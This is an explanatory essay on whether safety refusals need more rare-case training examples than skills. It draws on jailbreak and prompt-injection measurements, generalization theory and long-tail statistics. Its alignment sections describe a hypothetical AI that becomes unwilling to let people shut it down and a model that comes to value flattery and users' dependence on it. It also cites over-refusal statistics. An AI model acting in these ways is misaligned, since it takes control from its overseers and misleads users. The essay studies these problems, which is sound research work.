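# Does safety training need more rare-case examples than capability training?

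## The question and the terms it needs

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on a vast body of text, which gives it its knowledge and skills. They then train it on a far smaller set of examples that teach it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. Sometimes a model refuses a harmful request written in plain English but answers the same request in a rarer form that it can still follow. Researchers disagree about what these failures show. Safe behaviour may need disproportionately many examples of rare cases, or skills might need just as many if anyone held them to the same standard.

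*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) reports a test of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 200 harmful requests. The model complied with none of them in English. It gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the versions in 59 other languages, which kept the harmful purpose but varied the particulars. An answer counted as harmful only if it complied with the request, so in those cases the model had understood what the user wanted. Not every model has such a gap. Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied with 0.5% of the requests in English and 0.4% in translation, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%).

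A model that answers a harmful request in a rare language may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and failed to act on it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tried to distinguish these failures in three small models from 2024. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages that are common on the web, but only 43.9% in six rare ones, including Yoruba and Khmer. A pattern of internal activity that marked harmful requests in the common languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare ones, although the signal was weaker. A complete inability to detect the harm therefore cannot explain many of the failures, at least in models of that size and age.

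### How a model learns skills and refusals

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and uses billions or trillions of examples. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge. Developers then refine it in *post-training*. They may show it requests with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), show it pairs of a better and a worse answer (preference training), or reward it for answers that pass some check (reinforcement learning).

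*Safety fine-tuning* is training after pretraining that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. *Capability training* teaches knowledge and skills, whether during pretraining or later. Purpose distinguishes the two, so fine-tuning a model on mathematics problems is capability training even though it happens after pretraining.

A typical safety example pairs a harmful request with the answer the developer wants. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) distinguishes two components that answer can have: a short, formulaic statement that the model will not help, and a rationale that names the particular concern, such as illegality or physical danger. The statement is nearly the same in every example, but the requests vary, and much of the dispute is about how many different requests a model has to see before it learns when to refuse.

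Olmo is convenient for comparing the amounts of safety and capability training because its developers publish the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining text for the 32-billion-parameter version. Supervised fine-tuning for the chat version used 2,152,112 prompts, of which 110,295 (about 5%) came from three safety collections. Preference training added 259,922 prompts, about 10% of them from the same collections.

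Prompts can be roughly converted to tokens. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that a safety example in Olmo's preference data averages about 54 tokens of request and 612 of preferred answer. If the fine-tuning examples are of similar length, they total about 73 million tokens, or one token for every 75,000 in pretraining. This somewhat understates the safety data because it leaves out the preference stage and an earlier round of fine-tuning that the chat model's starting version had already gone through. Even if the true total were several times larger, it would still be a very small fraction of the pretraining data.

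The gap does not settle the question, because pretraining has to teach languages, facts and reasoning from nothing, whereas safety fine-tuning starts from a model that already knows a good deal about poisons, fraud and the law. A small data set could be enough to teach the model to refuse harmful requests that draw on this knowledge. It could also be far too small to teach the model to refuse unusual ones, which it would then keep answering until someone wrote examples for them.

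### Failures and how researchers count them

Safety fine-tuning can fail in two ways. A model may answer a harmful request, or it may commit *over-refusal*, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a programmer who asks how to kill a process on a computer may get a lecture on violence. Both errors need to be measured, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with almost none of the harmful requests that Neuwinger and colleagues sent it in any language, but it also refused 31.8% of harmless requests built on the same sentence patterns. Olmo refused 4.6% of the harmless requests. Both percentages may overstate over-refusal, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some of the refusals were probably reasonable.

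A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. It does not have to be clever, and even a plain translation of a request counts if it has that effect. A *universal jailbreak* is one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as most questions about biological weapons. It matters more than a jailbreak that works on a single request, because an attacker who has it does not have to search again for each new question.

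*Red-teaming* is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, by hired experts, volunteers or other AI models. Its results can take the form of a *yield curve*, the number of distinct failures found, plotted against the effort spent looking. A curve that flattens suggests that the searchers are running out of failures they know how to find. (Other searchers with other methods may still find more.)

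The most common measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which a model gives the harmful answer. The 13.7% for Olmo is such a rate. It depends as much on which requests the testers chose, who or what judged the answers, and what counted as one attempt as it does on the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of these rates are between unlike things because of such differences. For example, suppose each try at a request has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others. A tester who tries each request once will report a rate of about 5%. One who tries each request twenty times and counts it as broken if any try succeeds will report about 64%, for the same model and the same requests.

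### What rare cases cost

Requests to a model have a *long tail*, meaning many kinds of case that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Vocabulary is a useful example because it also has a long tail, and linguists have measured it. *Lexical Profile of Newspapers Revisited* (Ha, 2022) analysed about 12 billion words from online newspapers and magazines in 20 countries and calculated how much of the text a reader would know after learning a given number of the most common word families. A word family is a headword with its inflected and derived forms. The figures below assume that the reader also recognises names, acronyms, interjections and obvious compounds.

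| Word families learned | Share of the text covered | Unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 77.9% | about 1 in 5 |
| 4,000 | 96.1% | about 1 in 26 |
| 7,000 | 98.2% | about 1 in 55 |
| 11,000 | 99.1% | about 1 in 114 |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | about 1 in 270 |

The first thousand families cover more than three quarters of the text. Learning 25,000 families instead of 11,000 adds half a percentage point of coverage.

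The share left uncovered at each step corresponds to the *missing mass*, the total probability of all kinds of case missing from the training data. For a reader who has learned 7,000 word families, the missing mass is 1.8%, which is the chance that the next word on the page belongs to a family the reader hasn't learned. Nobody has a complete list of the kinds of request a model may receive, but statisticians have a formula for estimating the missing mass from a sample.

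How many words a reader must know depends on the purpose. Someone reading for the gist can tolerate one unknown word in twenty, while comfortable reading requires closer to one in fifty. The *required failure rate* is the highest share of failures acceptable for a given use. The *coverage cost* is the number of training examples needed to bring failures below that rate. For reading, Ha's count puts the coverage cost at 4,000 word families for a limit of one in twenty, 7,000 for one in fifty and 11,000 for one in a hundred. Even the full list is not enough for a limit of one in a thousand.

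The last basic term is *transfer*, which is how far training on some kinds of case improves behaviour on kinds not trained on. Word families are an example. A reader who knows "decide" can usually make out "decision" and "undecided", which is why linguists count the family once. Without transfer, a learner would have to study every form separately and would need a much longer list to read the same newspaper at the same tolerance. Missing mass and failure rate are different quantities because a model fails on an unseen kind of request only where its training on other kinds does not transfer.

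The comparison with reading is limited because some people who send requests to a model look for the cases it handles badly, whereas newspaper writers do not choose words to defeat the reader. A kind of request that makes up a millionth of ordinary traffic can be the first thing those people try. Once someone has discovered that a rare kind of request works, its natural frequency may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model will receive it.

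### The claim and the three answers to it

With these terms, the claim that safety training needs more rare-case examples than capability training comes apart into three statements:

- Safe behaviour has a high coverage cost, because developers must supply many examples of rare cases before a model refuses reliably.
- Skills do not have this cost; a model becomes good enough at them for ordinary use without such a supply.
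- The reason for the difference is that refusal transfers less well than skill, and not that people set a stricter required failure rate for it.

Each of these statements could be true or false independently of the others. Safety training might need only a modest number of well-chosen examples to bring failures on rare requests down to the required rate. Capability training might need many examples, if models also failed on unusual problems in programming or medicine and only more examples of such problems fixed those failures. The statements about how many examples each needs could also both be right while the statement about the reason was wrong.

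Invented numbers can illustrate that last possibility, which is the hardest to see from outside. Suppose that the kinds of case missing from the training data make up 2% of the cases a model encounters, both for a skill and for refusal. If the skill carries over to nine in ten of the missing cases, it fails 0.2% of the time. If refusal carries over to only half of them, it fails 1% of the time. If both must fail no more than 0.5% of the time, the developer has to collect more examples for safety but not for the skill, only because refusal transfers less well. Now suppose that both carry over to nine in ten, so that both fail 0.2% of the time, but users accept a failure rate of 1% for the skill and only 0.01% for refusal. The developer again has to collect more examples only for safety, but now the stricter standard is the whole reason.

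A company might keep adding rare cases to its safety data year after year because safety training transfers weakly to new cases, or because safety is held to a stricter standard. If the cause is weak transfer, a better training method might change how well models generalize. If the cause is the standard, any skill will need the same rare cases once people rely on it where errors do serious harm, and a method that improved only refusals wouldn't change that. Telling the two causes apart requires comparing skills and refusals at the same required failure rate and on cases equally far from the training data, and an attack success rate alone controls for neither.

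This question has three competing answers. The first is that safety transfers less than capability. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early version of this answer in *Jailbroken*, arguing that pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of data than safety training, so a model has skills in areas where nobody has taught it to refuse. The second is that skill and refusal both become unreliable in rare cases, but people notice this more in refusal because they tolerate fewer failures there. The third is that a model that already recognises harm needs few examples to learn to refuse, and the failures that persist come from how developers train it, not from how many rare cases they have collected.

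## The view that safe behaviour transfers less well than skill

Supporters of this view make two different claims. Some claim that a model keeps its skills on unusual requests where its safety training no longer makes it refuse. Others claim that a system's skills will carry over to new situations but its *alignment*, which here means having the goals that the developers intended, will not. A model could refuse every harmful request in a test and still have bad goals, or have good goals and still misjudge a request in Khmer. Evidence for one claim is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other.

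### Why refusals might fail where skills do not

In 2023 Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and proposed two causes for the safety failures they found. They called one *competing objectives*. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These aims are usually compatible, but refusing some requests would score well for safety and badly for the other two, and the model may then comply.

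The conflict appears in the formula that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, the model whose method GPT-4 built on. In simplified form, training maximises

reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

The reward represents human raters' preferences, including their preference for safe answers, and β and γ set the weight of the other two terms. Even safety training sacrifices some reward when a safe answer would move the model too far from its earlier behaviour. Adding examples of rare cases would not remove those two terms. Competing objectives may therefore explain why refusals fail, but this explanation gives developers no reason to expect that more examples would solve the problem.

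One objection is that the conflict comes from adding safety late. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes teaching it earlier, between pretraining and post-training. The models kept low attack success rates even after fine-tuning on general data that contained no safety prompts. When reinforcement learning rewarded both safety and usefulness, two small Qwen3 models with the early training also scored higher on both than the same models without it. These results fit the suggestion in *Jailbroken* that developers might have to build in human values from pretraining onwards. They also count against the stronger claim that safety and usefulness must always conflict.

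The conflict between safety and helpfulness may be harder to remove in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety gains survived later training for helpfulness. But the models did not find strategies that were both safe and helpful, although the data contained some. This was true whichever training came first, and also when the models were trained for both at once.

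The other cause, *mismatched generalization*, is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining, which bears directly on rare cases. Greater capability can widen the gap. Wei and colleagues put 32 harmful requests into one unusual form. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% of them and unclear answers to 91%, mostly because it could not read them. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%, compared with 3% when the same requests were in plain English.

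Claude v1.3 shows how narrow the effect of added training can be. Anthropic had apparently trained it against one family of jailbreaks, and it refused every harmful request in that form. It also refused a harmless request in the same form, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the form rather than the harm. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other jailbreaks in the test still worked. If every family needs its own examples, and a more capable model understands more families, then safety training needs more examples as models improve.

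The weak point in this argument is the inference from less data to less transfer. Wei and colleagues had no access to the companies' training data, so they inferred from the models' behaviour that certain forms were missing from it, and they acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. Safety training could also carry over to new forms by drawing on what the model learned in pretraining. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still attributes failures to limited safety data, which leads a model to *overfit*, or learn the particular patterns in its examples instead of the general rule. A direct test requires withholding known kinds of request from training and checking whether the model refuses them.

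Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) gave a mathematical version of this argument in *Mission Impossible*. They divided a request into a concept (what it is about) and a query (how the user asks). They assumed that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query changes only how likely each one is. They also assumed that a model gives sensible answers to queries that were not in its training data, and that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without eliminating them. They proved from these assumptions that some way of asking will still produce a harmful answer.

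The proof gives this view less independent support than it may seem to, because it assumes that skill carries over to new queries and that harmful answers remain possible, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. It also does not estimate how many examples would bring the failure rate below a required level.

*Jailbroken* concluded that models need "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. A weaker model that screens requests will miss harm in a form it cannot read, and a human checker may miss it too. Parity does not require equal amounts of data, because a model that judged requests with its own full understanding would have parity from the start. But that understanding may not be enough, as the failures that Aziz and colleagues found in rare languages suggest.

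### Whether safe behaviour is more complicated to learn

The explanations for weak transfer so far have been the training objective and the narrowness of the training data. Safe behaviour might also be inherently more complicated than skill, in which case it would transfer less well even with as much training data. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility for agents in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They compared agents trained to imitate a safe teacher with agents trained to imitate a teacher that did the same tasks but ignored safety.

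Their theory uses the *Lipschitz constant*, written L below, which is the most that a function's output can change for each unit of change in its input. Here the input is a task and the output is the best action. If L is low, similar tasks have similar best actions, so an example of one task is a good guide to others like it. If L is high, a small change in the task can greatly change the best action.

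This could affect how many examples are needed to cover the tasks. Suppose a simple learner copies the nearest example it has seen. Its error is then at most L times the distance to that example, so guaranteeing an error below ε requires an example within a distance of ε/L of every task. If tasks vary in d independent ways, the number of examples needed grows roughly as (L/ε)^d. For tasks that vary in ten ways, doubling L multiplies the number by 2^10, or 1,024. Neural networks usually generalise better than this learner, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not predict how many examples a real model needs.

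Slutzky and colleagues proved a result for one simple case, in which a controller steers a linear system and "safe" means limiting the damage from the worst possible disturbance. Under some technical conditions,

L(safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × L(unsafe)

‖A‖ measures how strongly the system's present state carries over to the next moment, ‖B‖ how strongly the controller's actions affect it, and ‖R⁻¹‖ how lightly those actions are penalised. The factor α, which is at most 1, measures how closely the extremes of these quantities coincide. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the multiplier is 1/(6‖A‖). That is about 17 when ‖A‖ is 0.01 and 1.7 when it is 0.1. At 0.25 it is 0.67, which no longer guarantees that the safe controller is harder to learn. But in the simulations, the safe controller consistently had the higher constant, even where the theorem gave no guarantee.

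They then measured how far trained agents departed from their teachers. The errors are comparable only within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Ignores safety | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Linear system | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids banned areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
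| Simulated quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Language-model agent | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Language-model agent | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The language-model agent, a small Llama 3.2 model, learned from GPT-5.2 to manage customer records in a simulated web browser. GPT-5.2 taught it with or without safety rules, such as warning the user about an invalid email address. The agent's error was about 7% higher on new tasks than on trained ones with the teacher that ignored safety, and about 57% higher with the teacher that followed the safety rules.

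This is a fairer comparison than one between pretraining and safety fine-tuning, because the agent and the tasks stay the same. However, the agent with the safe teacher has to learn extra rules as well as the task. Equally intricate rules unrelated to safety, such as a company's conventions for formatting records, might transfer just as badly. The gap would then come from complexity, and complicated skills would show the same gap. The error also counts every departure from the teacher, including harmless ones. Slutzky and colleagues note that they studied only imitation, which is one of several ways to train an agent.

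In a chat, unlike in these experiments, any complexity lies in deciding when to refuse, not in refusing. The results make it plausible that this decision could be hard to generalize, but they do not measure how hard. They also do not imply that more examples would be an efficient solution. Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough, and suggest looking for ways to represent tasks and safety rules that simplify the relationship between them.

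### Why good goals might not follow skills

The best-known argument about alignment, made by Nate Soares in 2022, concerns systems far more capable than those of its time. Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, argued that once capabilities start to generalize very well, they will generalize further than alignment. He imagined a company that trains an AI system in many games and simulations. The system pursues the goals it receives in English, lets its operators remove it from a game and answers moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the system becomes able to work in fields far from its training, where it still thinks accurately but is no longer willing to let people shut it down.

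Soares's explanation is that many different kinds of training lead to good reasoning, because the same logic underlies every task and so different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. But that logic doesn't determine what the system uses its reasoning for, and nothing comparable draws its goals towards those its developers prefer. Greater capability may even damage the alignment that training produced, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down before achieving it.

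His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it did so through hunger and sexual desire rather than an explicit wish to reproduce. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they invented contraception instead of making reproducing their overriding aim.

Pope (2023) rejected the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, whose title refers to the sudden change that Soares predicted. Other critics point out that evolution shaped human behaviour only indirectly, through genes, whereas AI training directly adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. They think AI training is more like how a person learns within a lifetime. Some add that humans have stayed fairly close to the things evolution could select for directly, such as eating, gaining status and raising children. Defenders reply that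 a difference in mechanism weakens an analogy without making it worthless, since a stricter rule would exclude most historical comparisons. That seems right, but a single weakened analogy is little evidence for a general law about training.

Supporters have added arguments that do not depend on evolution. One is that the principles of good reasoning are short and simple, while a full description of what people want would be very long, so training that favours simple solutions will find good reasoning more easily. Opponents answer that a model has to learn human values anyway to predict text, and that alignment may need only a pointer to them. Supporters also argue that capability attracts more investment, and that data about the world costs less than data about people's preferences. This economic argument is the most favourable to collecting more safety examples, because on this view the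 asymmetry comes from a shortage that money could reduce.

Current refusal tests can do little to settle the dispute. Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because he expects alignment to fail only after a system's capabilities have generalized much further. He admitted that sceptics may therefore stay unconvinced until it is too late. A model that answers harmful requests in Yoruba does not confirm his prediction either, because a gap in its safety training would explain the failure without any change in its goals.

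### Errors of skill and errors of value

Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, gave a more detailed account of the asymmetry in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written at the company Goodfire and published on 19 August 2026. His argument does not require a sudden jump in capability and has two main premises, one about what training rewards and one about what happens when a capable agent finds a flaw in itself.

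Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly it is doing. The premise about training is that general skill reduces almost any loss, while good values do not. Developers never fully know what their training rewards, because the data contains wrong labels, the software has bugs and the model finds strategies nobody considered. A model still gains skill despite these mistakes. For example, if a developer trying to teach a model about the weather accidentally loads Spanish Wikipedia, the model will learn less about the weather than intended, but it will still know more than before.

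Values are harder to get right than skills. Human raters may reward agreeableness more than sincerity, so a sincere model scores worse than a flattering one. A model that spends time wondering whether endless calculus problems are the best use of its efforts may lose out to one that simply solves them. Bushnaq therefore thinks that a truly aligned model would often not have the lowest loss, and that its developers might not even recognise its behaviour as what they wanted.

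One objection is that developers also train on preferences, so training pushes on values too. If they penalise a model whenever they catch it lying, it may become less inclined to lie in similar situations, even if honesty is not the policy with the lowest possible loss, because training does not have to find that policy. But the penalty depends on what people notice, and they notice least where a model's work is longest and hardest to check. The premise is therefore still plausible as a claim about the direction of the pressure. Experiments would have to show how strong the pressure is and whether careful feedback can outweigh it.

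In the first of two examples for the premise about self-correction, flawed training data has taught a hypothetical model that answers to logarithm problems almost always start with the digit 2. The model later uses a logarithm in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulation goes wrong. A capable model can trace the fault to the logarithm, recalculate it and ignore its habit. It can do this without help from its developers because the error interferes with its task.

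Suppose developers try to teach a model to be nice, but their raters sometimes reward flattery. The model ends up valuing both things that seem nice and people's psychological dependence on it. If it notices this second desire, it has no failed simulation to show that something is wrong. It may decide to change, but it will judge the change by the values it already has. It could drop the flattery, drop the niceness, or blend them into something new. Bushnaq concludes that small flaws in alignment don't tend to correct themselves the way small flaws in skill do.

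A developer could try to give the model a lasting desire to value whatever its trainers want it to value. Bushnaq accepts that this is possible, but argues that it leaves the original problem in place, because training would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to govern the model's decisions.

The claim about skill can be challenged on different grounds, because self-correction works only if the model can detect that something has gone wrong, as Bushnaq acknowledges. A program that fails to run gives a clear signal, whereas a model that gives someone plausible but wrong medical advice may never get any feedback. A correction made during one task also does not ordinarily change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so the same bad habit is present at the start of the next conversation. The logarithm example therefore applies well to an agent that can test its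 work but poorly to a chatbot that answers once.

### Why more examples might not help

Although this argument supports an asymmetry between skill and values, it does not imply that safety needs more rare cases. Bushnaq thinks the main obstacle is that training rewards the wrong thing and nothing outside the trainers' supervision corrects the result, rather than that models overfit or misunderstand what their supervisors want. If raters favour flattery in 5% of a thousand comparisons, a model trained on a hundred thousand comparisons from the same raters would learn the same mistake. Fewer examples could even be better if the developer used the time saved to check each one.

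Mismatched generalization has nearly the opposite implication. On this account, safety training teaches a sound lesson but covers too few kinds of request, so examples of the missing kinds should help, at least for those kinds. A developer who accepted both arguments would have to work out which fault caused a particular failure before deciding whether to collect more data.

Refusals also have a standard outside the model, which values lack in the suspension-bridge comparison. A developer can write down which requests a model should refuse, and a model that reasons before it answers can check a request against that text, much as it can check a calculation. The model must still be disposed to follow the text, and the text will not cover every case. But a model with that disposition could notice and correct a failure to refuse as it would an error of skill, even if its deeper values could not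 be corrected in this way.

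## The view that only the standard differs

Refusal training could need far more examples than skill training even if both generalized to new cases equally well. People mostly judge a skill by its average performance. A coding assistant that fails at one task in twenty is still worth paying for, because its users can redo the failed task. But people judge refusal by its worst case, since one set of working instructions for a weapon may do serious harm even if the model has refused many similar requests. On this view, skills fail on rare cases about as often as refusals do, but the failures are tolerable in most uses of a skill.

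A model's average and worst-case failure rates can differ greatly. If a kind of case makes up a share pᵢ of requests and the model fails on it with probability fᵢ, the average failure rate is the sum of pᵢfᵢ over all kinds, and the worst-case rate is the largest fᵢ. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request that makes up a millionth of its traffic, and never fails on anything else. Its average failure rate is one in a million, and its worst-case rate is 100%. The online essay *Defining alignment research* says that most machine-learning research tries to improve the average, and proposes a focus on the worst case as one mark of useful alignment research.

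People hold some skills, as well as refusal, to a strict standard. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power, rail signalling and medical devices, where engineers consider both how often a system fails and how severe the worst outcomes are. Landing an aircraft is a skill, and nobody would accept a 5% failure rate for it. If only the standard matters, training such a skill should take as many rare-case examples as training refusal.

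### What a stricter standard costs

A simple model shows how much the standard alone can matter. Suppose that the kinds of case form an endless list, from the most common to the least, and that kind number i has a probability proportional to 1/i². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the exact probability is

pᵢ = 6/(π²i²) ≈ 0.61/i²

The most common kind then accounts for 61% of cases, the second for 15% and the tenth for 0.6%. Suppose also that one example of a kind teaches the model to handle that kind perfectly, with no transfer to other kinds. The failure rate then equals the missing mass.

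A developer who knew the whole list could write one example for each of the n most common kinds. The remaining kinds would have a total probability of about 0.61/n, so 12 examples would bring the failure rate below 5%, and about 608,000 would bring it to one in a million.

Without such a list, the developer has to take examples as they come. A kind with probability p is absent from n random examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is

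M(n) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ ≈ 0.69/√n

The developer needs about 0.48/ε² examples to reach a required failure rate ε. The constant 0.48 comes from a general formula that Novikov derived in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) for any learner that masters situations one at a time.

| Required failure rate | Examples needed, choosing the commonest kinds | Examples needed, drawing at random |
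|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 190 |
| 1% | 61 | 4,800 |
| 0.1% | 608 | 480,000 |
| 0.01% | 6,100 | 48 million |
| 1 in a million | 608,000 | 480 billion |

Random drawing takes more examples because most new ones repeat kinds the model has already seen. The standard becomes 50,000 times stricter between the top and bottom rows. The number of examples needed rises 50,000 times for the developer with the list and 2.5 billion times for the one without it. If they were as long as the safety examples in Olmo's preference data, 480 billion examples would come to about 320 trillion tokens, nearly sixty times the text that Olmo's developers used for pretraining.

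These figures depend heavily on the shape of the tail, and nobody has shown that requests to a model follow 1/i². Novikov's formula covers any list in which probabilities fall as 1/i^(1+β), for which the missing mass falls as n^(−β/(1+β)). Cutting failures tenfold takes 100 times as many random examples when β is 1, about 32 times as many when β is 2, and 1,000 times as many when β is ½. If there were no tail, only K equally common kinds of request, the missing mass would fall as e^(−n/K), and going from 5% to one in a million would take only 4.6 times as many examples. A strict standard therefore requires vastly more examples only when there is a long tail.

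A developer can estimate the missing mass without knowing the list. The usual method is to count the examples that are the only one of their kind and divide by the total number of examples. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) traces this method to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma cipher. In the model above, about ten of the 190 random examples would be the only one of their kind, which gives the right answer of 5%. The estimate holds only for requests from the same source as the examples, and someone has to decide which requests count as the same kind.

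### Rare cases in ordinary learning

This calculation isn't specific to refusal. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) uses the same sum to explain why errors in machine learning tend to fall as a power of the amount of data. Hutter imagines a learner that classifies words by remembering those it has seen. After n examples, its remaining errors come mostly from words with a probability of about 1/n. For example, after a million examples it fails mainly on words that turn up about once in a million.

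Hutter's learner does not generalize as real networks do, so Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, trained networks on artificial data with layers of structure that a network could exploit. When the networks sorted items into classes, their errors fell at the rate Hutter's formula gives, but only after a long initial phase. When they predicted the next token, as language models do in pretraining, the frequencies of the rare features did not affect the rate at which errors eventually fell. The calculation may therefore describe training on a decision, such as whether to refuse, better than it describes pretraining.

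Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed that rare examples matter even for a learner judged only by its average accuracy. For instance, a photograph of a bird from an unusual angle may be the only one of its kind among n training images. It may be an outlier that will never recur, or it may belong to a group that makes up about 1/n of future images. The learner cannot tell which from one example, so it has to memorize the photograph in either case to get the best average accuracy. Feldman calculated how much error results from not memorizing such examples when 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 kinds, with the frequency of the i-th kind proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and a learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which is about 15%.

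Feldman cites evidence from real image classifiers trained under a privacy rule that prevents them from memorizing individual examples. They read 82.7% of photographed house numbers correctly, compared with 92.8% for the same models without the rule. Privacy methods also add noise, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

A strict standard can require disproportionately many rare examples even if there is no difference in transfer. Novikov calculated the best mix of training examples for a system that will meet four kinds of situation, making up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of its use. With five examples, the developer should leave out the rarest kind, and the system will handle about 84% of situations. With twenty, the developer should give the rarest kind about 20% of the examples, four times its share of use. The system then fails 0.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% if the twenty examples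 follow the natural proportions. A developer should therefore seek out rare cases only if it can tolerate few failures, whether the task is refusing or programming.

### How transfer lowers the cost

Suppose now that training carries over to a share t of the missing cases. The failure rate becomes (1 − t) × M(n), and the number of random examples needed becomes

n ≈ 0.48 × ((1 − t)/ε)²

For a failure rate of one in a million, transfer to nine in ten missing cases reduces the number of examples needed from 480 billion to 4.8 billion. Transfer to 999 in 1,000 reduces it to 480,000, which a developer could collect. The formula treats t as constant, which is probably optimistic, since the cases still missing after much training are likely to be the strangest ones.

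Transfer can be this powerful when cases are combinations of familiar parts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare things it has memorized to handle cases it has never seen. For example, 60 languages and 200 topics of harmful request make 12,000 combinations. Learning each combination separately would take at least 12,000 examples, while learning the languages and the topics separately might take only 260.

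### Many tries at the same thing

A strict standard also has to allow for the number of times that people try. If an event has probability p on each try and the tries are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 0.001, the chance is 9.5% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000.

For some skills this arithmetic helps the user. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem and a computer can check each proof, a thousand tries will produce at least one correct proof 63% of the time, and the user can throw away the other answers. Someone who wants a harmful answer can also throw away the refusals. So a model whose reliability on each try stays the same looks better at the skill and worse at refusing as the number of tries grows. The benefit depends on how well the answers can be checked, so a patient who cannot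 tell good medical advice from bad gains little by asking a thousand times. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which studies how to use a fixed number of tries, begins with a perfect checker and then considers checkers that make mistakes.

The formula has support from tests of both capability and safety. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, applied it to 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance that every try had failed shrank exponentially with more tries, as the formula predicts. The average of these chances usually shrank much more slowly, because a few problems or requests had a tiny chance of success on each try. Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance of success per try and the other half have none. The average chance is 5%, but after twenty tries 44% of the requests have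 succeeded, compared with 64% if all of them had a 5% chance.

Measurements of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, show the same slowdown. This is a different failure from answering a harmful request, but developers often report it by number of tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported success rates of 4.7% after one try, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If each try had a constant 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a later test of Claude Opus 5, with 40 coding scenarios and 200 tries at each. Attacks succeeded in 2.68% of tries, but at least once in 27 of the scenarios. The failure rate was therefore 2.68% when averaged over all tries, but 68% when a single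 successful attack counts as failing a scenario. With an extra safeguard that looks for injected instructions, attacks succeeded in 0.39% of tries and at least once in 11 scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers seldom get so many tries, and that repeating an attack makes detection more likely.

Short tests miss failures of this kind. A request with a 5% chance of a harmful answer will pass a test of three tries 86% of the time. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models about 225 prompts, first three times each and then up to 100 times. Models with similar scores in the short test differed by up to a factor of two in the long one, although some of the failures were incoherent rather than harmful answers.

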